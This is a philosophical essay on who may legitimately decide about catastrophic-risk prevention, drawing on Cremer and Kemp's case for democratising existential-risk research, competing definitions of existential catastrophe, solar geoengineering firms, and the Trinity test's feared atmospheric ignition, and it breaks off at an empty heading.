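# Democratic constraints on catastrophic-risk prevention: who decides which futures to protect, and by what means

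## Catastrophic risk, democratic legitimacy and the argument that joins them

Global catastrophic risks are dangers, such as nuclear war or a very severe pandemic, that could kill or gravely harm a large share of humanity. Governments, universities, foundations and companies look for ways to reduce them, and much of what they do or propose would affect people who never asked for it. Whether this work needs democratic approval is a question for moral and political philosophy, though the answer depends partly on how democracies have behaved. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes the fullest argument that such work does need democratic approval.

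### A plan to cool the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. It would mask part of the warming caused by greenhouse gases without removing them. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company founded by three physicists in 2023, is developing its own particle for this. It has raised $75 million in venture capital, according to *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, a critique of the company. Stardust estimates that three million tons of particles could cool the planet by 1.5 degrees Celsius for $30 billion, less than a single very large data centre costs, according to Latitude Media's *Inside the most sophisticated plan for solar geoengineering*. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that one founder, Yanai Yedvab, thinks it would be irresponsible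 not to prepare an option that could save lives as the climate crisis gets worse.

So a few people can get this far. Controlling the Earth's temperature alone is harder, and a researcher whose findings appear in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks rogue players are unlikely to manage it. Stardust says it does not want to try. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company's leaders would allow use only if a national government judged the technology safe and necessary, whereas Latitude Media reports that the company is waiting for explicit authorisation from multiple governments. The difference matters to other countries because particles in the stratosphere spread beyond the country that paid for them, and nobody on the ground can opt out. In April 2026, Hiar reports, the company published a 14-page white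 paper on safety, along with guiding principles that it describes as a voluntary code of conduct.

Few public rules govern these technologies. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and private firms increasingly pursue them for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days of talks on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

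In Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025), the founder of a geoengineering governance project at the University of California, Los Angeles, objects that no legitimate public body has yet decided whether or how to use aerosols. Once governments and international organisations had decided, private firms could reasonably help carry out the decision, much as they build highways. To the critic, Stardust's work looks more like letting highway builders define the whole system of goals that guides decisions about highways. The critic also doubts the company's safety claims, but holds that the most serious problems with aerosols concern who would control them and with what aims, and that these problems would remain even if the company's particle worked exactly as described.

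Other proposals would need surveillance or coercion more than money. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed fitting all citizens with cameras and microphones to protect against technologies that could devastate civilisation. A few people can draft such a plan or persuade a government to adopt it, but everyone would then live under it, which raises the question of who may decide.

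### The terms of the debate

*Global catastrophic risk* has no agreed threshold, but a common one is the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A pandemic as deadly as the Black Death would count. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, though writers disagree about what "potential" covers. An asteroid strike that killed everyone is a clear example, and many writers also include a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but not every global catastrophic risk is existential, because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people.

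Some people who work on these risks are motivated by *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The strong form holds that this is the key priority. A strong longtermist might fund work against engineered pandemics ahead of malaria nets, even if the nets would save more people alive now. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Suppose one world holds 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 8, and another holds 20 billion, each with 5. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so the total utilitarian prefers the larger world, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the smaller one.

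Uncertain options can be compared by their *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is certain to save one million lives, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 8 billion people and otherwise achieves nothing. The second has the higher expected value, at 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives, although it will almost certainly save nobody. Counting all the descendants those 8 billion people might have makes the figure enormously larger, so the second programme would still rank higher with a far smaller chance of success.

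*Response risk* is the harm that a measure against a danger may itself cause. The standard example for aerosols is termination shock. The particles hide warming only while somebody keeps replenishing them, so if a war or a large volcanic eruption stopped the system for a long time, the hidden warming would arrive quickly. Because of this risk, Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, asked whether using aerosols could be worse than the warming they are meant to prevent. SRM360's *What is termination shock* suggests, however, that the danger may be manageable, because states would have strong reasons to keep the system running and only a long interruption would do major damage.

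### Right, legitimate and popular

People arguing about programmes to prevent catastrophes often confuse whether a policy is right with whether it is legitimate or popular. A policy is right if it is the one people have most moral reason to adopt. It is legitimate if the people who chose it were entitled to make that decision for others. Its popularity is how many people favour it, which a good poll can measure.

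Suppose that Stardust's particle would save millions of lives with no side effects, and that the company released it tomorrow without asking anyone. One could think the result right and still deny that the company had the right to produce it. A world assembly in which everyone had an equal vote might approve a scheme that ruined the rains over half a continent, and its decision would be legitimate by most democratic standards but badly wrong. Popularity is distinct from both rightness and legitimacy. Parliaments can legitimately pass taxes that most voters dislike, and the leaders of a coup do not gain the right to rule because crowds cheer them.

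Real protests mix these complaints. Marcus describes two experiments that ended amid public opposition. In 2024, a team in Alameda, California, began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier, and residents objected that nobody had consulted them, which is a complaint about legitimacy. Saami people in Scandinavia opposed SCoPEx, a planned release of mineral dust over Sweden that was called off in 2021. They said the experiment itself was wrong because it violated their philosophy towards the Earth and would do nothing about the causes of climate change. A well-run consultation might have satisfied the Californians, but it's hard to see how it could have satisfied the Saami objectors unless the project's leaders had been ready to drop the experiment.

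Philosophers disagree about what legitimacy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which a government is legitimate if people accept its authority, from a normative sense, in which it must deserve that acceptance. The descriptive sense is close to popularity, which probably explains some of the confusion. Philosophers also disagree about whether legitimacy requires democracy, and whether a fair procedure is enough or the quality of the decisions counts too. The idea developed around the state, and how it applies to decisions that reach beyond any one state, including those about global risks, is less settled.

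*Democratic legitimacy* is narrower. A decision has it when everyone bound by the decision has an equal say in the procedure that produces it. Someone can admit that a programme lacks democratic legitimacy and still defend it on the grounds that it is right or that another source of authority, such as expertise, is enough.

### What makes a decision democratic

Cremer and Kemp take their definition of democracy from two books by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, *Democratic Reason* and *Open Democracy*. Democracy in this sense is rule by a large, cognitively diverse group, whose members approach problems in different ways and are entitled to equal power over the decision. They deliberate by exchanging reasons, then combine their preferences through a procedure such as majority voting.

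Decisions can be more or less democratic. An opinion poll on aerosols would aggregate preferences, but respondents would neither deliberate nor hold any power. At the Reykjavik summit, people deliberated for three days behind closed doors, and the rest of humanity had no vote. If an elected parliament authorised Stardust to go ahead, its own citizens would have a roughly equal say and foreigners would have none. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and then vote, does well on diversity and deliberation but leaves power with a small group unless a wider vote follows. Because Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a spectrum, they can ask for more democratic decisions about catastrophic risk without first designing a world parliament.

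They take a second definition from Landemore, who defines an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They call the study of existential risk elitist by this standard, because its main research centres cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors supply much of the money. By their count, Open Philanthropy alone had granted $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for work on potential risks from artificial intelligence by December 2021, though not all of the AI funding concerned existential risk.

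### Cremer and Kemp's argument

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge when they wrote the paper. Both institutes studied catastrophic risks, so the criticism came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp posted the paper in December 2021, and Open Book Publishers reissued it in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also reprints Tang and Kemp's article on aerosols. They spend much of the paper attacking the "techno-utopian approach", their critical label for work that combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that there is value in going beyond present human biology. They intend their argument for democracy to apply more widely.

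1. People disagree about the ends. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but beyond that they differ over which futures deserve protection and which risks are worth taking to reach them.
2. The project is collective. Anyone who sets out to protect humanity acts on behalf of the whole species, so there must be compelling reasons for excluding anyone's views.
3. Inclusive procedures judge better. How present actions will shape the distant future is an extremely hard question, and a diverse group that deliberates as equals has the best chance of answering it correctly.
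4. Inclusive procedures limit harm. Ordinary citizens would refuse extreme measures that a small group might talk itself into.

From this they conclude that research and decision-making should become more democratic. Researchers should recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and use surveys and assemblies to find out what futures the public wants. Policy recommendations should go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider pool of citizens.

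Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars of existential risk seek influence and have won it, rather than only writing papers and leaving the decisions to others. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, a British prime minister cited the philosopher Toby Ord, and a London think-tank brought the advice of leading researchers into government.

The argument depends largely on people wanting different futures. A transhumanist sees slowing down technology as a loss, while someone else sees it as a sensible precaution, so even choosing which risk to reduce favours some values over others. If everyone wanted the same future, choosing how to protect it would be closer to a technical problem that might be left to engineers. Surveys can test the empirical claim that people disagree in this way, but concluding that the disagreement limits what any one group may do also requires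 a moral premise. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be true, but argue that relying on one such view alone is risky when nobody can be sure which view is right.

The claim that the project is collective is mostly moral. A failed aerosol scheme would affect people in every country, but data cannot establish that all of them should therefore have a say, because that principle concerns what people owe one another.

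Cremer and Kemp make the empirical claim that inclusive groups judge better, and they support it with mathematical and computational work on diverse groups and with real deliberative experiments. The claim also assumes that there are correct answers to find, which is easier to grant for the probability of a pandemic than for which future is best.

The claim about harm is also empirical, since it predicts how voters and assemblies will behave. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens are extremely unlikely to consider sacrificing a billion living people for an infinitesimal improvement in the odds of a technological utopia in space, a trade they say the techno-utopian approach could recommend. The reason may simply be self-interest, since voters who know they could be among the dead are unlikely to approve. Cremer and Kemp call this a democratic fail-safe, and cite evidence that democracies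 prevent famines and make war less likely.

Since the steps rest on different grounds, they can fail separately. If the record showed that democracies handle catastrophic dangers recklessly, the claims about judgement and harm would fail, but people might still be owed a say over risks they have to share. Someone who doubts that people are owed a say could still want democratic control because it prevents disasters.

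## How ideas of a good future enter the definition of existential risk

Cremer and Kemp start from the claim that people want different futures. This affects what counts as an existential risk, because the term covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. People who hope for different futures will disagree about which losses are drastic enough to count.

### Four definitions

Bostrom (2002) introduced the concept in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called extinction in a sudden disaster a "bang". He used "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. By posthumanity he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much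 greater physical and intellectual capacities. A posthuman future could also go wrong, either in a "shriek", where it realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, or in a "whimper", where it gradually loses the things we value.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. He also added the word "desirable". An existential risk now threatened either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. He divided such risks into four classes:

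- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

According to Bostrom, the first two classes rest on purely descriptive criteria, while the last two require a value judgement.

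Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a problem with the word "permanent" in definitions of existential catastrophe. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since it's exactly the kind of event we should try to avoid. But if people do later escape, the loss wasn't permanent. They proposed that an event is an existential catastrophe if it wipes out a large share of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The regime's takeover would then be one catastrophe, and the later loss of any hope of escape would be another.

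In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord returned to potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that he deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves suggests that on the best understanding of "potential" this definition is equivalent to the one based on expected value, though she doesn't claim her argument is conclusive. If she is right, anyone using either definition needs a theory of value to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe.

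### Three futures

Suppose a nuclear war kills everyone next year. Or suppose people live on Earth for a billion years in a stable and fair society but never develop any major new technology. Or suppose our descendants enhance themselves until no biologist would classify them as *Homo sapiens*, and spread across many galaxies.

| Definition | War kills everyone | A billion fair years | Enhanced descendants expand |
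|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Catastrophe (a bang) | Catastrophe (a crunch) | Success, unless it is a shriek or a whimper |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Catastrophe (extinction) | Catastrophe (permanent stagnation) | Success, unless dismally flawed or later ruined |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Catastrophe, if the future was worth having | Depends on what we value and what else was likely | Depends on what we value |
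| Ord | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if our potential is far greater than this | Success, unless the descendants' future is worth much less |

Even the verdict on war involves a value judgement. Bostrom acknowledged in 2002 that his category of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Someone who expected the future to contain more misery than happiness could agree that the war was horrible for its victims and still deny that it reduced expected value. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction before technological maturity, whether or not that extinction would be bad all things considered.

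People disagree much more about the billion fair years. Both of Bostrom's definitions count them as a catastrophe, whether or not the people living through them are happy, because he chose posthumanity or technological maturity as the thing humanity must not miss. That choice is a value judgement. Bostrom defends it on the grounds that mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and he adds that a stagnant humanity might still be on Earth when the sun makes it uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. But to someone who cares most about justice and freedom, the fair society may already contain nearly everything worth having.

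Ord's answer depends on how far our potential exceeds that society. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is permanently giving up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may not suffer now but will lose a great deal later. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because parents know what educated adults can do with their lives, whereas nobody has seen a technologically mature civilisation.

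If we judge by expected value, the verdict on the fair society also depends on what would otherwise have happened. Someone who thinks it would be nine-tenths as good as the best possible future, and that humanity would otherwise have an even chance of dying out soon, should welcome it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe".

How we judge the third future depends on whether the descendants are a continuation of us and whether their lives are worth as much as ours. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we have reason to value. He says that permanently ruling out such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord also includes our descendants, according to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, but he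 counts it as a catastrophe if we replace ourselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Cremer and Kemp prefer to focus on *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing humans what future they want.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think these verdicts come from a shared outlook, the techno-utopian approach, which they describe as three connected beliefs. The first is that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous amounts of well-being, particularly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling. The second is that failing to realise this value, or losing the capacity to, would be an existential catastrophe. The third is that we have an overwhelming obligation to prevent such a catastrophe, including through exceptional actions.

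The approach draws on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism probably provides most of the case against the billion fair years on Earth. Even without enhancement, far more people could live on many planets than on one, so a total utilitarian would see staying on Earth as a huge loss.

The approach is an ideal type, so a writer can follow it without accepting every part. As evidence of its influence, Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom's two papers together had 1,046 citations in May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. Citations measure attention better than agreement, but they suggest which definitions newcomers to the field will meet first.

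In fairness to Bostrom, he presents his assumptions about value as a simplified case and discusses several other moral outlooks. Cremer and Kemp also say that his approach treats extinction in a nuclear war and the billion fair years as morally equivalent. That slightly overstates his position, since two events can belong to the same category without being equally bad. But he does call the other three classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and many people would find even that hard to accept.

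Ord's definition is more abstract, which Cremer and Kemp see as both a strength and a weakness. They note that the last chapter of *The Precipice* describes transhumanist expansion into space at length and with admiration, and that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe but doesn't explain why agriculture matters to our potential. They think Bostrom's explicit commitment to transhumanism at least lets readers who disagree see what they are rejecting.

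### Safety first, values later

Ord doesn't think humanity has to choose its future yet. *What is existential security*, a summary of part of his book, quotes a three-phase strategy: reach existential security, hold a "Long Reflection", and then achieve our potential. Existential security means that existential risk is low and stays low. Ord uses an example to show why a low but constant risk would not be enough. If the risk remained at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

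Once safe, people would try to find out which future is best. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post about the Long Reflection, quotes Ord's account of this search. Ideally, people would discover the true answer. If moral questions have no true answers, they would look for the view everyone would reach through an ideal process of reflection or, if such agreement proved impossible, the best compromise between the remaining views. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before making major irreversible changes. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), the philosopher Will MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years.

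Cremer and Kemp object that the plan is circular. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's potential, and people are supposed to work out what that potential is during the Long Reflection. They can't start the Long Reflection until existential risk is low. But to judge whether it is low, they would already have to know what that potential is.

Cremer and Kemp themselves raise the natural reply that some outcomes are bad on almost any view. If everyone dies, nobody will build a fair society, practise a religion, finish a scientific theory or settle another planet. We don't need to know which of these is best to see that extinction rules them all out. Bostrom similarly appeals to option value, the value of being able to choose later. He argues that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should protect our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

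This reply rebuts the charge of circularity in the case of extinction, though some people will still give survival less weight. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, discusses the argument that even people mainly concerned with preventing suffering should want humanity to survive, because wiser descendants can decide later whether to avoid a risky expansion into space. He responds that if wise and compassionate people control the future, most of the worst outcomes will already have been avoided. He is more worried about futures in which such people never get control, and keeping humanity alive does not prevent those. He still thinks option value is a real consideration, but a smaller one than its defenders often suppose.

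The reply is weaker for catastrophes other than extinction. A permanent collapse of civilisation would remove every way of life that depends on cities, writing or modern medicine, so most people have reason to fear it, but someone who values virtue or equality and is content with a simple life might lose little. The reply works better for a permanent world tyranny, because people who can never change course have lost their options whatever they value. Even so, Ord's examples of dystopias include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and believers in that religion might think that humanity had finally got things right.

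How to classify the billion fair years depends largely on whether people could change their minds. If every generation is free to develop new technology and declines, humanity hasn't lost any options. Convergence Analysis distinguishes losing our potential from keeping it and never using it well, and this society would at worst do the second. But it would still fit Bostrom's description of permanent stagnation, which requires only that humanity never reaches technological maturity. If a government instead enforced a ban that nobody could ever lift, humanity would lose options, but whether that was a catastrophe would depend on how valuable those options were. Cremer and Kemp argue that keeping options open presumably means keeping the morally valuable ones open, which requires some idea of what is valuable.

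Waiting also has drawbacks. In 2002, Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, many of whom would like to avoid death and become posthuman. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies saved most of them, and a reflection lasting centuries would be a disaster. Bostrom left open whether the view was right.

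Humanity would also have to make political choices before it began to reflect. Ord says that lasting security will require major changes to norms and institutions. He considers artificial intelligence the largest source of existential risk over the next century, and he recommends research on making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp use this as an example, asking why he doesn't recommend moratoria or citizen surveys instead. A person with no hopes for advanced AI would have less reason to risk building it.

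It's also unclear who would do the reflecting. *Reading List Preview* compares the Long Reflection with the Renaissance, which people remember as an age although most people alive then took no part in it. The post warns that those who reflect at length may come to think that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough, and then lose sympathy for them. Ten billion participants would avoid the first problem, but only if they had a fair way to turn their debate into a decision.

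### Studying risks apart from values

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject so that scientists who study risks don't have to settle these questions. "Extinction ethics" would cover how good or bad human extinction is and why. "Existential ethics" would compare different forms of society and the futures they make possible. Other researchers would study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more or less likely, a task closer to ordinary risk analysis.

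Some work already studies extinction risk without relying on a particular idea of a good future. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify extinction risks by how they start to cause damage, how they grow into global catastrophes and how they reach everyone, and look for a layer of defence at each stage. A biologist and an engineer could use this scheme to study pandemics together even if one wanted space settlement and the other opposed it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as if it were the chance of extinction.

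A researcher who studies only extinction may overlook the worst part of a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. A list of causes of extinction would include the volcano but not the regime, which had done most of the damage long before. Cremer and Kemp could reply that such regimes belong to existential ethics, and they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

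Separating the two kinds of work helps more with estimating risks than with deciding what to do about them. Even if scientists agreed that worldwide surveillance would halve the chance of an engineered pandemic, whether to accept it would depend on how much privacy and freedom are worth and how bad the pandemic would be. Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some debate about existential ethics.

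### What people want

The evidence on whether people share the values of the techno-utopian approach is thin. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Total utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, so it must have fewer supporters. But the survey is evidence about the approach's premises more than its conclusions, since someone can hope that humanity settles other planets without being a utilitarian of any kind.

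Cremer and Kemp's evidence on transhumanism is weaker. In 2007 the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members. Of the 760 who responded, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This shows that the association attracted a narrow group, but not how many outsiders would agree with it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They infer that the whole vision is a fringe position from how uncommon its parts seem to be, which is reasonable, though a direct survey could overturn it.

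Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second war would end human history, which may have barely begun.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed lay people's judgements about extinction. According to Cremer and Kemp, these judgements overlapped with experts' theoretical arguments in some contexts but depended heavily on the question's framing. Caviola and others found that support for adding future people also varied with context. If people answer differently when the wording changes, many may not have settled views. This is one reason Cremer and Kemp want surveys alongside deliberation, in which people have time to hear arguments before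 they answer.

Bostrom also thinks it plausible that most of the world's population would come to favour reducing existential risk after thinking it through. He is probably right about extinction. It's much less obvious that most people would decide, after careful discussion, that a fair society lasting a billion years on Earth would be a catastrophe.

### Whether unusual values are a problem

An unpopular view may still be true, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, and majorities have accepted terrible things. But MacAskill's example of moral error, in the interview that MichaelA quotes, is Aristotle, who was brilliant, took ethics very seriously and still defended slavery. If he could be so wrong, a small group of philosophers shouldn't be confident that it has found the best future either.

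A second reply is that no definition of risk can be free of values. Bostrom points out that a risk is by definition a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so it presupposes a standard of evaluation. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but they object that the values in the leading definitions are unusually specific and sometimes hidden. The reply doesn't answer that objection. Anyone who thinks it bad for humanity to end can count extinction as a catastrophe, but counting the billion fair years as one too requires a much more particular view of what humanity is for.

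Defenders can also point out that people from many moral traditions would condemn extinction. Bostrom mentions a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and the religious idea that God might object if we destroyed his creation. But he also cites James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, does think extinction would be wrong, but because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause rather than because it would prevent future people from being born. Her reasons would apply strongly to a nuclear war, but hardly at all to a fair society that never left Earth.

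The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, comes closer to caring about the long-term future for its own sake. He thinks we owe loyalty to a shared human project that includes building a more just and peaceful society, pursuing knowledge and art, and having children who can carry these on. A nuclear war that killed everyone would end that project, while a fair society that lasted a billion years could fulfil most of it. Someone who agreed with Adams would therefore have good reason to prevent the war but little reason to put the fair society in the same category as the war.

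## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

People who agree about which futures to protect can still disagree about who may put them at risk. In the 1940s a few physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb might destroy all life on Earth, and they did so in secret. They seem to have got the physics right, but that doesn't settle whether they were entitled to make the decision.

### The Trinity test

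On 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, built by the secret Manhattan Project, in a New Mexico desert test called Trinity. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the project, had considered by 1942 the "terrible possibility" that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy they released might then make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. The hydrogen in seawater might react in the same way.

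Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nuclei add energy, but hot electrons radiate it away, and most of that radiation passes through the nearby air without heating it. In 1946 three of the project's scientists wrote up a comparison of these gains and losses. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger wherever they were uncertain, they found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science reports that they also concluded that only bombs far larger than any under consideration could reach the necessary temperatures, and that even then the electrons would lose so much extra energy to light that a chain reaction would be impossible. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

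They wrote that report a year after the test, and later accounts differ about what the physicists believed before it. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, said in 1991 that several scientists had done the calculations during the war and found ignition "incredibly impossible". He said Enrico Fermi was joking about a danger physicists had already ruled out when he took bets before the test on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. But Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told the novelist Pearl S. Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck published his account in 1959 and wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that no such probability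 had ever existed, because ignition was "simply impossible".

Bethe is the more reliable source on the physics, but Compton's threshold is interesting even if nobody ever needed it. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later. Compton apparently thought a risk just below this level was acceptable, a judgment he could not have derived from calculations about nitrogen.

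In both accounts, the people who raised the danger, calculated it and judged the answer good enough all worked on the bomb. Neither account, as Inside Science relates them, mentions anyone consulting Congress or the public. The project was accountable to an elected government, but Americans were only about 6% of the people who would have died.

Somebody had to decide for everyone else who would check whether ignition was possible, how pessimistic to be and how much certainty was enough. Ignition was impossible all along, but Oppenheimer didn't know that when he first considered it. Those decisions would have mattered just as much if the answer had been less reassuring.

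### A claim to a say

The simplest reason to think everyone should have had a say is that everyone would have died. Under the more general *all-affected principle*, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a version of it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem of deciding who belongs to a democracy. The members can't settle this by voting, because they would first need to know who may vote. Membership could instead depend on whose interests are affected, since votes exist largely to protect people's interests. But nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, so Goodin argued that the principle should cover everyone whom any of the options might affect. He recognised that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

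That sounds absurd for a decision about parking in Canberra, but much less so for one that might burn the atmosphere, because everyone then has a great deal at stake.

The rival *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to the people over whom a government claims authority. Under this principle, a farmer in Brazil in 1945 would have had no vote on the Trinity test, even if it endangered him, because the United States claimed no authority over him. Both principles would give a say to everyone watched under Bostrom's proposal to fit everyone with cameras, since the scheme would also command them. The principles have different implications for putting particles in the stratosphere, which could change the weather over a country without anyone giving an order there. The usual definition of democratic legitimacy, an equal say for everyone bound by a decision, is closer to the all-subjected principle,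 so Cremer and Kemp need a further premise to show that people who are merely at risk should have a vote.

A defender of the narrower principle could say that the farmer had a right to safety, which is different from a right to vote. My neighbours can demand that I drive carefully without getting a vote on my trips. But they do vote for the people who set the speed limit, and the farmer had no comparable influence over how much risk a foreign laboratory could run. So the all-affected principle may be more plausible as a claim about who should make the rules than as a demand for a referendum before every experiment.

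Giving everyone a say is impractical if each person gets a veto. Suppose each person in 1945 had a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a proposal. Among 2.3 billion people, about 2,300 would object, so a rule of unanimous consent would block almost everything. Blocking a proposal can also put people at risk. If one person could stop a vaccination programme, that person would be exposing everyone else to the disease without their consent. A say therefore has to mean a share in the decision, and some people will face risks they voted against.

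There is also no institution that could hold a fair world vote. The United Nations was founded three months after Trinity, and its General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Many of the governments voting there never won a free election. But the lack of a world electorate doesn't entitle whoever has the bomb to decide alone. The project's leaders could have asked physicists with no stake in it to check the calculation, or asked elected officials to decide how much risk was acceptable. Neither would have satisfied Goodin's principle, but either would have come closer than leaving the decision to the people building the bomb.

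### Equals who disagree

Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from the fact that people often need a common policy while disagreeing in good faith about what it should be. Majority voting lets them choose one without pretending that they agree, and it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighting all views equally. According to Mittiga's summary in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), Thomas Christiano holds that democracy is the fairest and most effective way for equals to resolve disagreements about values. On this argument, people are owed an equal procedure even if it doesn't produce better decisions. Whether large groups also judge catastrophic risks well is a separate question.

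One of Compton's colleagues could have agreed with him about every fact in nuclear physics and still thought a risk of three in a million far too high, accepting only one in a billion. If Compton's figure had won because he ran a laboratory, his view of how much danger a victory was worth would have counted for more than everyone else's, even though running a laboratory gave him no special insight into that question.

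This argument is about how equals should decide, not which people have to be included. A vote among Americans would have treated Americans as equals and ignored everyone else, so extending the argument to the whole world requires something like the all-affected principle. People with equal votes can also be unequally exposed to a risk. Everyone would have died if the atmosphere had ignited, but a majority might approve an aerosol scheme knowing that any drought would harm only other people.

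I think many democrats would admit that losing a vote is easier to accept when there will be another one. People who dislike a tax can campaign to repeal it, but those who voted against an experiment that destroys the atmosphere can't do anything afterwards. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for decisions that carry irreversible risks. But a higher threshold also makes it easier for a minority to block protection against a plague, and deaths from a plague are irreversible too.

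### Trading one danger for another

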